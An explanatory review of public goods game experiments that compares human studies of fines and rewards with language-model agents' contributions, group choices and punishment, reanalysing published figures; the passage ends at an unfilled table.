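# Sanctioning and reward institutions among language-model agents in public goods games

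## The game, the sanctions and what people do with them

A public goods game is an experiment from behavioural economics about paying for something that everyone shares. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number greater than one and splits the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in, which economists call free-riding. Paying taxes, joining a neighbourhood watch and cutting carbon emissions have the same structure.

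Many experimenters add a step in which players can spend tokens to fine or reward one another. These fines and rewards are called sanctions, and a group whose rules allow them is a sanctioning institution. Economists have studied people playing these games for decades. More recently, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play them to learn whether the models free-ride, whether they will spend tokens to get others to contribute, and how closely their behavior resembles that of people.

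In a related design, the commons game, players take from a shared resource that regrows between rounds, such as a stock of fish. If they take too much, the resource collapses and nobody can take any more.

### The payoff

Let $e$ stand for the tokens a player receives at the start of a round, $c_i$ for what player $i$ contributes, $N$ for the size of the group and $\alpha$ for the multiplier. Player $i$ then earns

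$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}.$$

The bracket holds the tokens that the player kept, and the fraction is one equal share of the multiplied pot. If the player moves one more token into the pot, the bracket shrinks by 1 and the fraction grows by $\alpha/N$, the return per token. When this return is below 1, the player loses $1 - \alpha/N$ on every token contributed. The loss doesn't depend on what the others contribute, because their tokens enter the sum separately. Contributing zero is therefore a selfish player's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Yet each token contributed raises the group's total by $\alpha - 1$, so for any multiplier between 1 and the size of the group, contributing benefits the group but lowers the contributor's own payoff.

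Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play a version of the game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A player who contributes a token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, while the group as a whole gains a net 0.6 tokens. Each player receives another 20 tokens per round to spend on sanctions and keeps any that are left.

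If all seven players contribute everything, the pot of 140 tokens is multiplied to 224 and each player receives 32. With their 20 unspent sanctioning tokens, they each end with 52. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 40, made up of the original 20 and the 20 sanctioning tokens. If one player keeps everything while the other six contribute in full, the pot of 120 becomes 192 and each share is 27.4. The free-rider also has 40 unspent tokens and ends with about 67.4, which is 15.4 more than from contributing. The six contributors each end with 47.4.

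### What a fine does and what a reward does

In this game, each punishment token costs the sender 1 token and takes 3 from the target. A free-rider who receives five loses 15 tokens but still ends up slightly better off than by contributing. If each of the six contributors sends one, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute.

| What happens in the round | Each free-rider | Each contributor | Whole group |
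|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | – | 52 | 364 |
| Nobody contributes | 40 | – | 280 |
| One player keeps everything | 67.4 | 47.4 | 352 |
| The same, and each contributor spends one punishment token on that player | 49.4 | 46.4 | 328 |

In the last row, even after six fines, the free-rider finishes the round with more than any of the players who imposed them. The fines deter free-riding only because the free-rider could have had 52 by contributing. A player who looked at the neighbours' earnings instead would still see the free-rider earning the most.

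Fining also costs the group 4 tokens for each punishment token, 1 from the sender and 3 from the target, so the six fines cost 24. Turning one free-rider into a full contributor adds 12 tokens a round to the group's total, so the group needs two rounds of full contribution from the target to recover the loss. If the target does not change, the group does not recover it.

A reward token costs the sender 1 and gives the receiver 1, so the group's total stays the same. If all seven players send one token to each of the other six, everybody still ends with 52, so players can reward each other often without changing any payoff. Rewards are also a weak incentive for a selfish player. To offset the 15.4 tokens that a player gains by free-riding, the others would have to send 16 reward tokens, whereas six punishment tokens would have the same effect. The player would also have to keep those 16 tokens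 rather than pass them on.

That last condition leads to a second dilemma. If all seven members contribute in full and six of them each send one reward token to every other member, each of those six gives six tokens, gets five back and finishes on 51. The seventh gives none, gets six and finishes on 58. Fines have the same problem. When a free-rider reforms, every other member gains about 4.6 tokens a round (52 instead of 47.4), including those who paid for none of the fines. Economists call this second-order free-riding: contributing to the pot but leaving the cost of sanctioning to others. It is harder to spot than ordinary free-riding because a second-order free-rider's contributions look exemplary. Özgür Gürerk's doctoral thesis in economics, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), treats it as the real puzzle about sanctioning groups. These groups need some members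 who pay to punish, and those members earn less than fellow cooperators who don't.

### Why selfish players should never sanction

When everybody knows how many rounds there will be, an argument called backward induction rules out fining as an investment for a selfish player, even though, by the arithmetic above, paying one token now might seem to bring 4.6 extra in each later round. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) sets out the argument for its own game, and it also applies to the seven-player game.

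Selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing and sanction nobody in any round, so each earns 40 tokens per round. This follows from working backwards from the last round. Sanctions come after contributions, so a fine in the last round cannot affect later behaviour, and a selfish player will not spend tokens on one. Every player can foresee this, so nobody fears a fine and nobody contributes. In the round before, a fine cannot change what will happen in the last round, so again nobody fines and nobody contributes. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and to rewards as well as fines. Selfish players would also have no reason to prefer a group with sanctions to one without, because they would earn 40 tokens per round in either.

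The argument holds only if every player cares only about their own tokens, can follow the reasoning, and knows that the others are the same. Everybody must also know which round is the last. Otherwise the induction cannot start, and paying to fine someone can be in a selfish player's interest. Fehr and Gächter announced the number of rounds so that any fines they saw would have to come from something other than calculated self-interest.

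### How people play

Without sanctions, people start out fairly generous, but most eventually stop contributing. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment, but by the last round 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to the many people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. The average contribution falls when enough players aim slightly below it.

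Fehr and Gächter tested whether fines would stop this. They put 112 students in groups of four, gave each 20 tokens a round and set the return per token at 0.4. Participants played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from the pot stage by 10 per cent, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten, unlike the flat 1-for-3 fines. The screen listed the other members in a fresh random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a grudge.

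In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens without fines and 17.0 with them. The gap widened over time, and in the last round the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. With fines, 82.5 per cent of participants contributed all 20 tokens in that round, even though the backward-induction argument for contributing nothing is simplest there. Other participants moved to a new group every round, so they could hardly expect to profit from the improved behaviour of someone they had fined. They still paid to fine others, and contributed 12.3 tokens on average in the last round, against 1.9 without fines.

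Low contributors received most of the punishment. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings from the pot stage. Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment alone. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced fines and dropped in the first round after they removed them. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2000.

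Fehr and Gächter's participants could not choose whether their group had fines. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose a group with sanctions, in an experiment that *Science* published in 2006 and that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later ran with language models. Eighty-four participants played in seven populations of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each person chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed to the chosen group's pot. The endowment, the multiplier and the prices of fines and rewards were the same as in the seven-player example. Members of both groups received the extra 20 tokens, so the tokens favored neither choice.

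*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reprints the original figures, which show that 36.9 per cent of participants joined the sanctioning group in the first round. Before round five, its members earned an average of 36.7 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone, while members of the sanction-free group averaged 42.6. Later, the sanctioning group earned more than the sanction-free group. In the last round, 92.9 per cent of participants were in the sanctioning group, contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 out of a possible 52. The few left in the other group contributed 3.2.

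Only about 22 per cent of the high contributors in the sanctioning group punished, and the rest left punishment to them. Second-order free-riding was therefore widespread among people too, but the group still flourished because a minority of punishers was enough to keep the threat credible. A language model that contributes but never fines anyone behaves like most of the high contributors in this experiment, but a group made up entirely of such models differs from the human group because it has no punishers.

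Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants. Five laboratories met all three criteria that the team had set in advance for participants' final choice of group, contributions and earnings. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group had no statistically significant advantage in earnings, and in Oxford too few participants, 63.9 per cent, ended up in it. In the first round, between 52.8 and 68.8 per cent of participants in each laboratory chose the sanctioning group, compared with 36.9 per cent in 2006. The 2006 result is therefore a weak benchmark for people's first choices, but a much firmer one for their later migration to the sanctioning group.

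The pot in this design is shared only among the members of the group a player has joined, so the return per token falls as the group grows, from 0.8 with two members to 0.13 with twelve. Keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains a player 17.3 in a full group of twelve, 15.4 in the seven-player version and 12 in Fehr and Gächter's groups of four. This difference in incentive alone can make contributions differ between studies.

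Rewards did little to sustain cooperation. Gürerk separated the two kinds of sanction in follow-up experiments, offering some participants a group with fines only and others a group with rewards only. The group with fines did as well as the original. In the group with rewards, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels. He attributes this to cooperators giving rewards mostly to other cooperators, so the rewards never reach the free-riders. He also tried a version in which only a team leader could sanction. Almost all leaders chose rewards at first, but most later switched to fines, and cooperation under the rewarding leaders eventually broke down completely.

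In another experiment, Gürerk told new participants how an earlier population had fared with fines. These participants were much less reluctant to join the punishing group than uninformed ones, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on fines. A language model's training text very probably includes accounts of these famous experiments, so the model may resemble the informed participants more than the uninformed ones.

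Fines do not help everywhere, because some people aim them at contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without fines and ten with them. The return per token was 0.4, and a fine cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person fined. They define antisocial punishment as fining someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. The comparison is with the punisher's own contribution, not the group average, so a player who gave 3 tokens and fines a player who gave 5 counts as an antisocial punisher, although both gave little. A full contributor who fines another full contributor also counts.

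In some cities people hardly ever fined contributors, and in others they fined them as harshly as free-riders. With fines available, contributions averaged 18.0 tokens in Boston and 17.7 in Copenhagen, but 6.9 in Riyadh and 5.7 in Athens. Without fines, the averages ranged only from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. The more antisocial punishment a city's students handed out, the less they contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90), and in five of the 16 cities the option to fine made no significant difference to contributions. Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. People who were fined in one round were more inclined to fine contributors in the next. They never learned who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects.

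This study makes it risky to speak of a single human level of cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, for instance, compares language models with the round-by-round choices of the 96 students in St. Gallen. Those students contributed an average of 10.1 tokens without fines and 16.7 with them, near the cooperative end of Herrmann and colleagues' range. A model that contributed much less than they did might still be typical of participants in Athens.

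### A language model as a player

A language-model agent is a language model that receives the rules and history of the game as text each round and replies in writing with its move. An ordinary program runs the game by sending the model a prompt, reading the number of tokens stated in the reply, calculating everyone's payoff and writing the next prompt. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change between rounds. The agent's only memory of earlier rounds is what the program copies into the prompt.

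The experimenter decides how much of the game's history each agent sees. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give each agent its own decisions, stated reasons and results from the previous five rounds, along with anonymised data on what the players in both groups chose, contributed, spent on sanctions and earned. The program shuffles the players' labels every round, so an agent cannot single out the player who fined it. The games last 15 rounds, and by round 12 an agent no longer sees its own record of the first six. People in the 2006 design could remember earlier rounds, and their screens also showed averages over all of them. Teo shows his agents only their own history and the anonymous contributions of the others.

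The wording of the prompt also matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask the agent for a decision and a verbal justification, but deliberately give it no goal, such as collecting as many tokens as possible or being fair. The agent can therefore treat the game as a contest or as a joint project. It also has nothing at stake, because its tokens have no monetary value, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students took home 34 dollars on average.

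A group of agents also varies less than a group of people, or varies for other reasons. Some students in a laboratory group will be willing to punish and others won't, but agents that run on the same model differ only in their histories and in the random element of the model's word choice. Teo makes this point when explaining why he compares whole distributions of choices rather than matching agents to individual people. It matters particularly for sanctions, because the human groups depended on a minority who were willing to pay to fine others, and copies of one model may all be willing to do so or all unwilling.

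The models fall into two kinds. A reasoning model has had extra training, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. A conventional model, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "traditional", has not. Their conventional models are DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their reasoning models, all from OpenAI, are o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini. The prompt asks every agent for a justification, so the conventional models also give reasons, but they do less working before they answer. The two groups also differ in size, maker and training data, so a gap between them may not come from reasoning. The closest to a controlled comparison is the team's runs of o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

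## Choosing between a group with sanctions and a group without

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one language model play the 2006 game to see whether they would gather in the sanctioning group, as people had. Each round, an agent chooses a group and then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute there, answering a separate prompt for each decision. Members of the sanctioning group then see what the other members contributed and answer a third prompt, about how many punishment and reward tokens to send to each of them. The agents never talk to one another.

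The team ran five games with most models but only one each with o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort, because of the cost. A game cost about $55 with o1-preview, but only $8.39 with o3-mini at high effort, not much more than the $7.16 for GPT-4o, which played five. All the games took place between January and March 2025, so the results concern models from 2024 and early 2025.

### How the game differs from the human version

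The 2006 participants played in populations of twelve for 30 rounds, and the agents play in populations of seven for 15. The shorter game probably matters little, because the human sanctioning group was already contributing 89.9 per cent of its tokens by round 10, according to Gürerk. The make-up of the population matters more. In the first round, 13.1 per cent of the participants joined the sanctioning group, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors, and Gürerk credits such players with establishing cooperation. A population of twelve people includes one or two of them on average, but if the population is seven copies of one model, all of them may behave this way, or none may.

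The prompts give agents no explicit goal, but they contain hints of one. Each entry in the sample record of an agent's past rounds ends with the agent's rank, which could encourage the agent to treat the game as a contest. The prompt for choosing a group also includes an instruction to reason deeply about the best strategy.

The printed prompts give the number of the current round but not the total, so the backward-induction argument against contributing and sanctioning has no known last round to start from. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take it as a sign of rigidity that an o3-mini agent contributed as usual in round 15 without considering the end of the game, but the agent may not have known that the game was ending.

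The return per token rises as a group shrinks. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, so contributing everything is the selfish choice and there is no dilemma. The human experiment avoided this case. Under its rules, as Lo Iacono and colleagues describe them, a lone member earned 40 tokens and made no decisions. The formula in the agents' prompts has no such exception. In round 14, an o1-preview agent worked out that it could earn 52 tokens by being alone in the sanctioning group and contributing everything. It also wrongly concluded that full contribution was best for it whatever the others did.

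A contribution of 20 tokens is therefore not always a sign of cooperation. The agents also can't be sure of their return, because the contribution prompts give each agent's group but not the number of others who joined it that round. They have to guess from earlier rounds.

### What the models chose and contributed

The four conventional models contributed most of their tokens and almost never free-rode, which the team defines as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning models contributed less but differed widely from one another.

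| Players | Mean contribution, of 20 | Choosing the sanctioning group | Contributing 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| People in 2006 | 18.3 in the sanctioning group, 2.9 in the other | 36.9% in the first round, 92.9% in the last | Close to 0 in the sanctioning group by the end |

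Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare Llama's 18.71 tokens with the human 18.3 and conclude that the best conventional models match or exceed people. But Llama's figure is an average over all agents in all rounds, whereas the human figure covers only people who were in the group with sanctions at the time. In the first round of the human experiment, the two groups together contributed only about 9.3 tokens per person, and roughly a third of the participants gave 5 or fewer. The 92.9 per cent describes only the end of the game, as the team's table notes. Llama's agents reached the same outcome as people, but without most of the reluctance and free-riding that people showed first.

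The o3-mini result resembles the replications more than the 2006 experiment. In the last round of Lo Iacono and colleagues' replication in Valencia, 91.7 per cent of the students were in the sanctioning group, where they contributed an average of 10.7 tokens. Like o3-mini at medium effort, these students chose a group with fines but contributed only about half their tokens.

### Four trajectories

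Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed during the game. Contributions rose with all four conventional models, and all of these except GPT-4o-mini moved quickly and almost unanimously into the sanctioning group. Contributions collapsed with o1-mini, stayed nearly fixed with o3-mini at low and medium effort, and fluctuated with o1-preview and with o3-mini at high effort.

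The team reports one agent's stated reasons for each pattern. Three of these agents, running on Llama, o1-mini and o3-mini, started the same way but diverged after round one. In that round, all three joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens, which they described as a moderate or balanced amount.

As the others gradually contributed more, the Llama agent increased its own contribution to push the level up further. It gave 18 tokens in round three and 20 by round six.

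All seven o3-mini agents, run at medium effort, treated 10 tokens as the group's norm and contributed that amount in each of the 15 rounds. None sent a fine or a reward, because none deviated. Each earned 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than if they had all contributed fully. In round seven, one agent wrote that staying at 10 minimised the risk of triggering sanctions. The threat of fines may therefore have kept contributions from rising as well as from falling.

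The o1-mini agent ended round one with a payoff of −10.71 tokens. It had kept 10 tokens and had 20 more for sanctions, so the other copies of the model in its group must have spent at least eight punishment tokens on it, or at least 15 if it spent nothing on sanctions itself. By its own account, the other members had also contributed about 10 tokens, so its contribution was not unusual. It then moved to the sanction-free group, citing the fines as its reason, and stayed there, contributing nothing. In this case, punishment drove a moderate contributor out of the group instead of making it contribute more.

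At first, people reacted to early fines in much the same way. Gürerk reports that free-riders earned 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the sanction-free group in round one, and that more people free-rode in the sanction-free group in round two. But as contributions in that group dwindled, so did profits, and people moved back to the sanctioning group. The o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time, or about two agents in seven, so they probably seldom had a prosperous sanctioning group to return to.

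The o1-preview agent moved back and forth between the two groups. In the sanction-free group it contributed nothing and received a safe 40 tokens. When it saw that members of the sanctioning group were earning more, it joined them and contributed 20. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this pattern unstable, but many people did the same. In the 2006 experiment, 80.3 per cent of those who moved from the sanction-free group to the sanctioning group raised their contribution, and 27.1 per cent went from 0 to 20.

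The swings may also reflect the number of games played rather than the models themselves. The two models in the unstable category are the only two that played just one game. Averaging five games smooths out swings that happen at different times in each, so any of the other models might have looked unstable in a single game.

### Working out how much the agents punished

The team reports what each model contributed and what it earned. Together, these two numbers reveal how much it punished. The calculation is not in their paper, but it follows from the rules. Let $\bar{c}$ be the mean contribution and $\bar{p}$ the mean number of punishment tokens that an agent sends per round, both averaged over all the agents in both groups. The mean payoff is then

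$$\bar{\pi} = 40 + 0.6\,\bar{c} - 4\,\bar{p}.$$

The 40 is what an agent earns when nobody contributes or sanctions. Each contributed token adds a net 0.6 to the total, regardless of how many members share it, and each punishment token subtracts 4. Rewards do not appear because they don't change the total.

The formula works only if members of the sanction-free group also keep the 20 sanctioning tokens, and if the program does not round negative payoffs up to zero. The agents' records support both assumptions. In the o1-preview agent's records, players in the sanction-free group contributed nothing and earned 40, and the o1-mini agent's payoff of −10.71 shows that payoffs could fall below zero. The formula also fits the human data. In the first round of the 2006 experiment, people in the sanction-free group contributed 7.17 tokens on average. The formula predicts a payoff of 44.30 for that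 contribution, the same figure that Lo Iacono and colleagues list.

For o3-mini, the calculation gives the following results.

| Reasoning effort | Mean contribution | Payoff if nobody had punished | Actual payoff | Implied punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 45.57 | 43.71 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 46.64 | 41.47 | 1.29 |
| High | 12.57 | 47.54 | 36.95 | 2.65 |

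At high effort, the agents contributed more than at the lower settings but still earned less than the 40 tokens that seven complete free-riders would have earned. Contributions added 7.5 tokens per agent per round, but punishment destroyed 10.6. Over the whole game, the seven agents sent each other about 278 punishment tokens.

People also punished heavily, but only in the early rounds. The same formula implies that members of the human sanctioning group each sent a little over two punishment tokens in the first round, probably around three per round over the first few rounds, and about 0.05 in the last, when nearly everybody was contributing in full. The early punishment lowered their earnings but led to later cooperation. The o3-mini agents at high effort averaged nearly as many punishment tokens per round over all 15 rounds as people did in the first few, but their contributions still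 averaged less than 13 tokens.

The o3-mini game in which every agent gave 10 tokens and nobody sanctioned was not typical of medium effort. Each agent earned 46 tokens a round in that game, but the average over five games was 41.47, so the other four must have averaged about 40.3, with around 1.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. A model can count as "no change" because its contributions stay steady, even if its agents spend a good deal on punishing each other.

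Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that models which chose the sanctioning group more often generally earned more. Membership itself does not raise a group's total earnings, which increase only when members contribute more or punish less. The team's charts show that one of the two "no change" models always joined the sanctioning group and the other mostly avoided it. Medium effort always joined, so low effort must be the one that mostly avoided the group, and it earned about 2 tokens more per round than medium effort.

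### Why the models rewarded more than they punished

People in the 2006 experiment sent 1.66 punishment tokens for each reward token. Every model sent more reward tokens than punishment tokens, with a ratio of punishment to reward between 0.00 and 0.50 for the conventional models and no higher than 0.88 for any model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the models may not understand deterrence and may simply favour friendly interactions.

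The paper's examples suggest a simpler explanation for Llama. Once all seven agents contribute 20 tokens, there is nobody to punish. The Llama agent wrote that it would reward everyone equally and might punish those who contributed less, if there were any. In round 13 it called the unused power to sanction crucial for dealing with future free-riders. No free-rider appeared, so it is unknown whether the agent would have paid to fine one.

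People who reached full cooperation also had nobody to punish, but they used both punishment and reward less and less, and the ratio of punishment to reward stayed fairly stable. Llama's agents kept giving rewards, which costs them nothing when everybody gives equally and pushes the ratio towards zero.

A low ratio of punishment to reward tokens doesn't mean that a model punished little. Llama's ratio was 0.06 and o1-mini's was 0.60. Suppose that a Llama agent sends two reward tokens to each of the other six agents every round. At a ratio of 0.06, it also sends about 0.72 punishment tokens per round. Suppose that an o1-mini agent sends one reward token, and therefore 0.6 punishment tokens, in each round it spends in the sanctioning group. It is in that group only 28 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.17 punishment tokens over all rounds. In this invented example, Llama punishes about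 four times as much as o1-mini, although its ratio is one-tenth as high. Measuring how much a model punished requires the number of punishment tokens, which can be calculated from the payoff formula.

Rewards can also benefit some members at the expense of others. The o1-preview agent recalled earning 66 tokens in round nine, more than the 52 that each member gets when everybody cooperates. It had contributed 20 tokens and received 19 reward tokens, and under the payoff rules it must have sent no more than five. It later cited this round as a reason to return to the sanctioning group, but a member can earn that much only if other members give away more than they receive.

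It is doubtful that the rewards caused the cooperation. In the human data, each punishment token a person received was associated with a contribution about 0.44 tokens higher in the next round. Gürerk found no such effect for rewards, and the estimate was slightly negative. The Llama agents may have contributed because they were already inclined to. Testing this would require running the same agents without any sanctions, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not do in any of their variations.

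### Do the reasoning models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to strategies that make sense for the individual but harm the group. o1-mini fits this description well, as it contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69.3 per cent of its decisions, and its agents explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

The free-rider label fits o3-mini poorly. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode by the paper's definition and joined the sanctioning group more reliably than Llama. At low effort, it contributed 9.28 tokens on average while mostly staying in the group without sanctions, where a calculating free-rider would have contributed nothing.

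As o3-mini's reasoning effort rose, its contributions went up from 9.28 to 11.07 and then 12.57 tokens, which is also evidence against the idea that thinking for longer makes a model free-ride. Its earnings fell because the agents punished more. A study that looked only at earnings could easily mistake this costly enforcement for a failure to contribute.

The figure for high effort comes from one game, so only the step from low to medium is based on repeated games, and that step also involves a change of group. All three settings use the same model, which OpenAI had already trained to reason, so the comparison shows the effect of longer thinking but not of that training.

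The third reasoning model, o1-preview, played only one game, in which it cooperated fully for some stretches and free-rode for others. Of the three reasoning models, then, one clearly free-rides, one contributes about half and sometimes punishes heavily, and one played too little to classify. The reasoning models contributed much less than the four conventional models, but it is too broad to say that reasoning models free-ride.

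### The reasons the agents gave

To find out why the models behaved differently, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written justifications into 15 categories, such as payoff maximisation, cooperative argument, risk aversion and free-riding. A justification could belong to several categories. The team then compared the conventional models, whose contributions rose, with the rest.

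Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5 per cent of the conventional models' decisions about how much to contribute and 28.1 per cent of o1-mini's. They appeared 51.5 percentage points less often in the two unstable models' decisions than in the conventional models'. o1-mini's reasons included Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic idea of a best response to what others do, 32.3 points more often than the conventional models' reasons did, and the benefits of free-riding 28.2 points more often. In decisions about which group to join, control over the game or over other players appeared as a reason 38.4 points more often for the conventional models, and keeping things simple appeared 26.9 points more often for o1-mini.

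The conventional models' justifications mentioned their own gain almost as often as o1-mini's did, although the team describes the contrast as one between pro-social and self-interested reasoning. Some kind of economic reason appeared in 94.5 per cent of the justifications for choosing a group, both for the conventional models and for o1-mini. For contributions, the shares were 86.4 per cent for the conventional models and 92.0 per cent for o1-mini, a difference within the margin of error. The Llama agent, for example, wrote that contributing 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a group of seven, this is a mistake unless the contribution persuades others to contribute or to reward the agent. Some of the conventional models' apparent goodwill may be a failure to notice that free-riding earns more.

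When o1-mini's agents were in the sanctioning group and deciding whom to fine or reward, 82.6 per cent of their justifications included a social reason, compared with 91.2 per cent for the conventional models. Morality or fairness came up in 35.2 per cent of the conventional models' decisions about fines and rewards, but in only 0.4 per cent of their decisions about which group to join.

Some of the detailed figures cannot be right. For o1-mini's contribution decisions, the team gives 6.3 per cent for risk management as a whole but 20.8 per cent for risk aversion, which is one of its parts. The same 20.8 per cent appears for the unstable models. The team gives no confidence intervals for this set of figures, many of which are identical across patterns to the last decimal. The main gaps do not depend on these figures, but we can infer little about reasoning models in general from their confidence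 intervals, because o1-mini is the only model in the collapsing pattern.

A justification is also weak evidence of what caused a decision. GPT-4o classified the short explanation in the agent's reply, not the longer chain of thought that a reasoning model produces before replying. An agent that has decided to contribute nothing will naturally describe free-riding, so the categories partly restate the behaviour they are meant to explain. Agents also did not always do what they wrote. In one round, the o1-preview agent explained why it should contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

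### Changing the rules and the wording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the details of the game by changing one detail at a time for Llama and o1-mini. They ran each changed version only once.

| Change | Llama: mean contribution | o1-mini: mean contribution | o1-mini: choosing the sanctioning group | o1-mini: contributing 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
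| None (average of five games) | 18.71 of 20 | 5.39 of 20 | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 18.73 of 20 | 3.95 of 20 | 26.7% | 76.2% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 18.80 of 20 | 1.43 of 20 | 12.4% | 90.5% |
| Punishment token takes 1, not 3 | 18.80 of 20 | 6.14 of 20 | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Punishment token costs 3, not 1 | 18.47 of 20 | 3.33 of 20 | 20.0% | 81.9% |
| Endowment of 10 | 9.47 of 10 | 4.96 of 10 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
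| Endowment of 40 | 34.33 of 40 | 6.05 of 40 | 19.0% | 81.9% |

Llama barely reacted to any of this. Its agents contributed just as much when a fine took only 1 token from its target, which is too little to deter a selfish player unless other members send a great many fines. This is another sign that something other than the threat of punishment kept Llama contributing.

The o1-mini agents still contributed less throughout, but their behaviour varied more. With an endowment of 10 tokens, they contributed half of it and chose the sanctioning group half the time. A multiplier of 2.5 reduces the net loss on each token contributed, and in a group of two it turns that loss into a gain, yet o1-mini gave less with this multiplier than in any other version. Each version was played only once, so this could easily be chance, since an early round of fines that scatters the agents can affect the rest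 of a game.

Free-riding rates are hard to compare across endowments because the cut-off stays at 5 tokens, which is half of an endowment of 10 but an eighth of an endowment of 40. With 10 tokens, even Llama has a free-riding rate of 6.7 per cent, or seven decisions out of 105. Seven agents giving half their tokens in the first round, as the Llama agent did in the original game, would produce this rate.

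The team also rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project. The sanction-free group became the "Independent Group" and the sanctioning group the "Accountable Group". The instructions said that punishment tokens were for punishing members who invested too little, and presented the extra 20 tokens as part of joining the Accountable Group. With these changes, o1-mini chose the Accountable Group 28.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as before, but its free-riding rate fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. The team considers the core behaviour unchanged, which is fair for Llama and for o1-mini's choice of group, but the fall in o1-mini's free-riding is too large to dismiss without more games.

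Llama and o1-mini were also the two clearest cases before these checks. The team did not run the checks on o3-mini or o1-preview, whose classifications are most in doubt.

### Later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of this game with models from 2026. The closest work is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Guzman Piedrahita. It found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning switched on. The contrast between conventional and reasoning models may therefore have been limited to the models of 2024 and early 2025. However, a single-round game is a poor guide to this one, because players have no later rounds in which they could benefit from fining someone or setting a good example.

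*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) changes the institution by adding managers and elections to games of this kind. Teo and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measure how the option to punish affects contributions, but not whether agents would choose to have that option.

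## Peer punishment in fixed groups over many rounds

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, only agents that chose the sanctioning group faced fines, so the effect of the fines is hard to separate from the effect of choosing that group. A simpler design gives agents no choice of group and compares games with and without a punishment stage.

Alsobay (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 human participants. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. Agents may therefore resemble people even if they lose more to fines than they gain from cooperation, but not if they contribute less when they can fine each other.

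### With and without fines in one family of models

Teo made this comparison with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models from 2024. They ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Groups of four played ten rounds under the same rules as the St. Gallen students, with 20 tokens each, a return per token of 0.4 and the same price for fines. In the version with punishment, an agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other members.

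Without fines, the students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The agents' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The table below gives last-round contributions for models trained to follow instructions, under neutral wording. The targeting slope is the extra punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive slope means that agents who contributed more were punished more.

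| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last round, no fines | Last round, with fines | Difference | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
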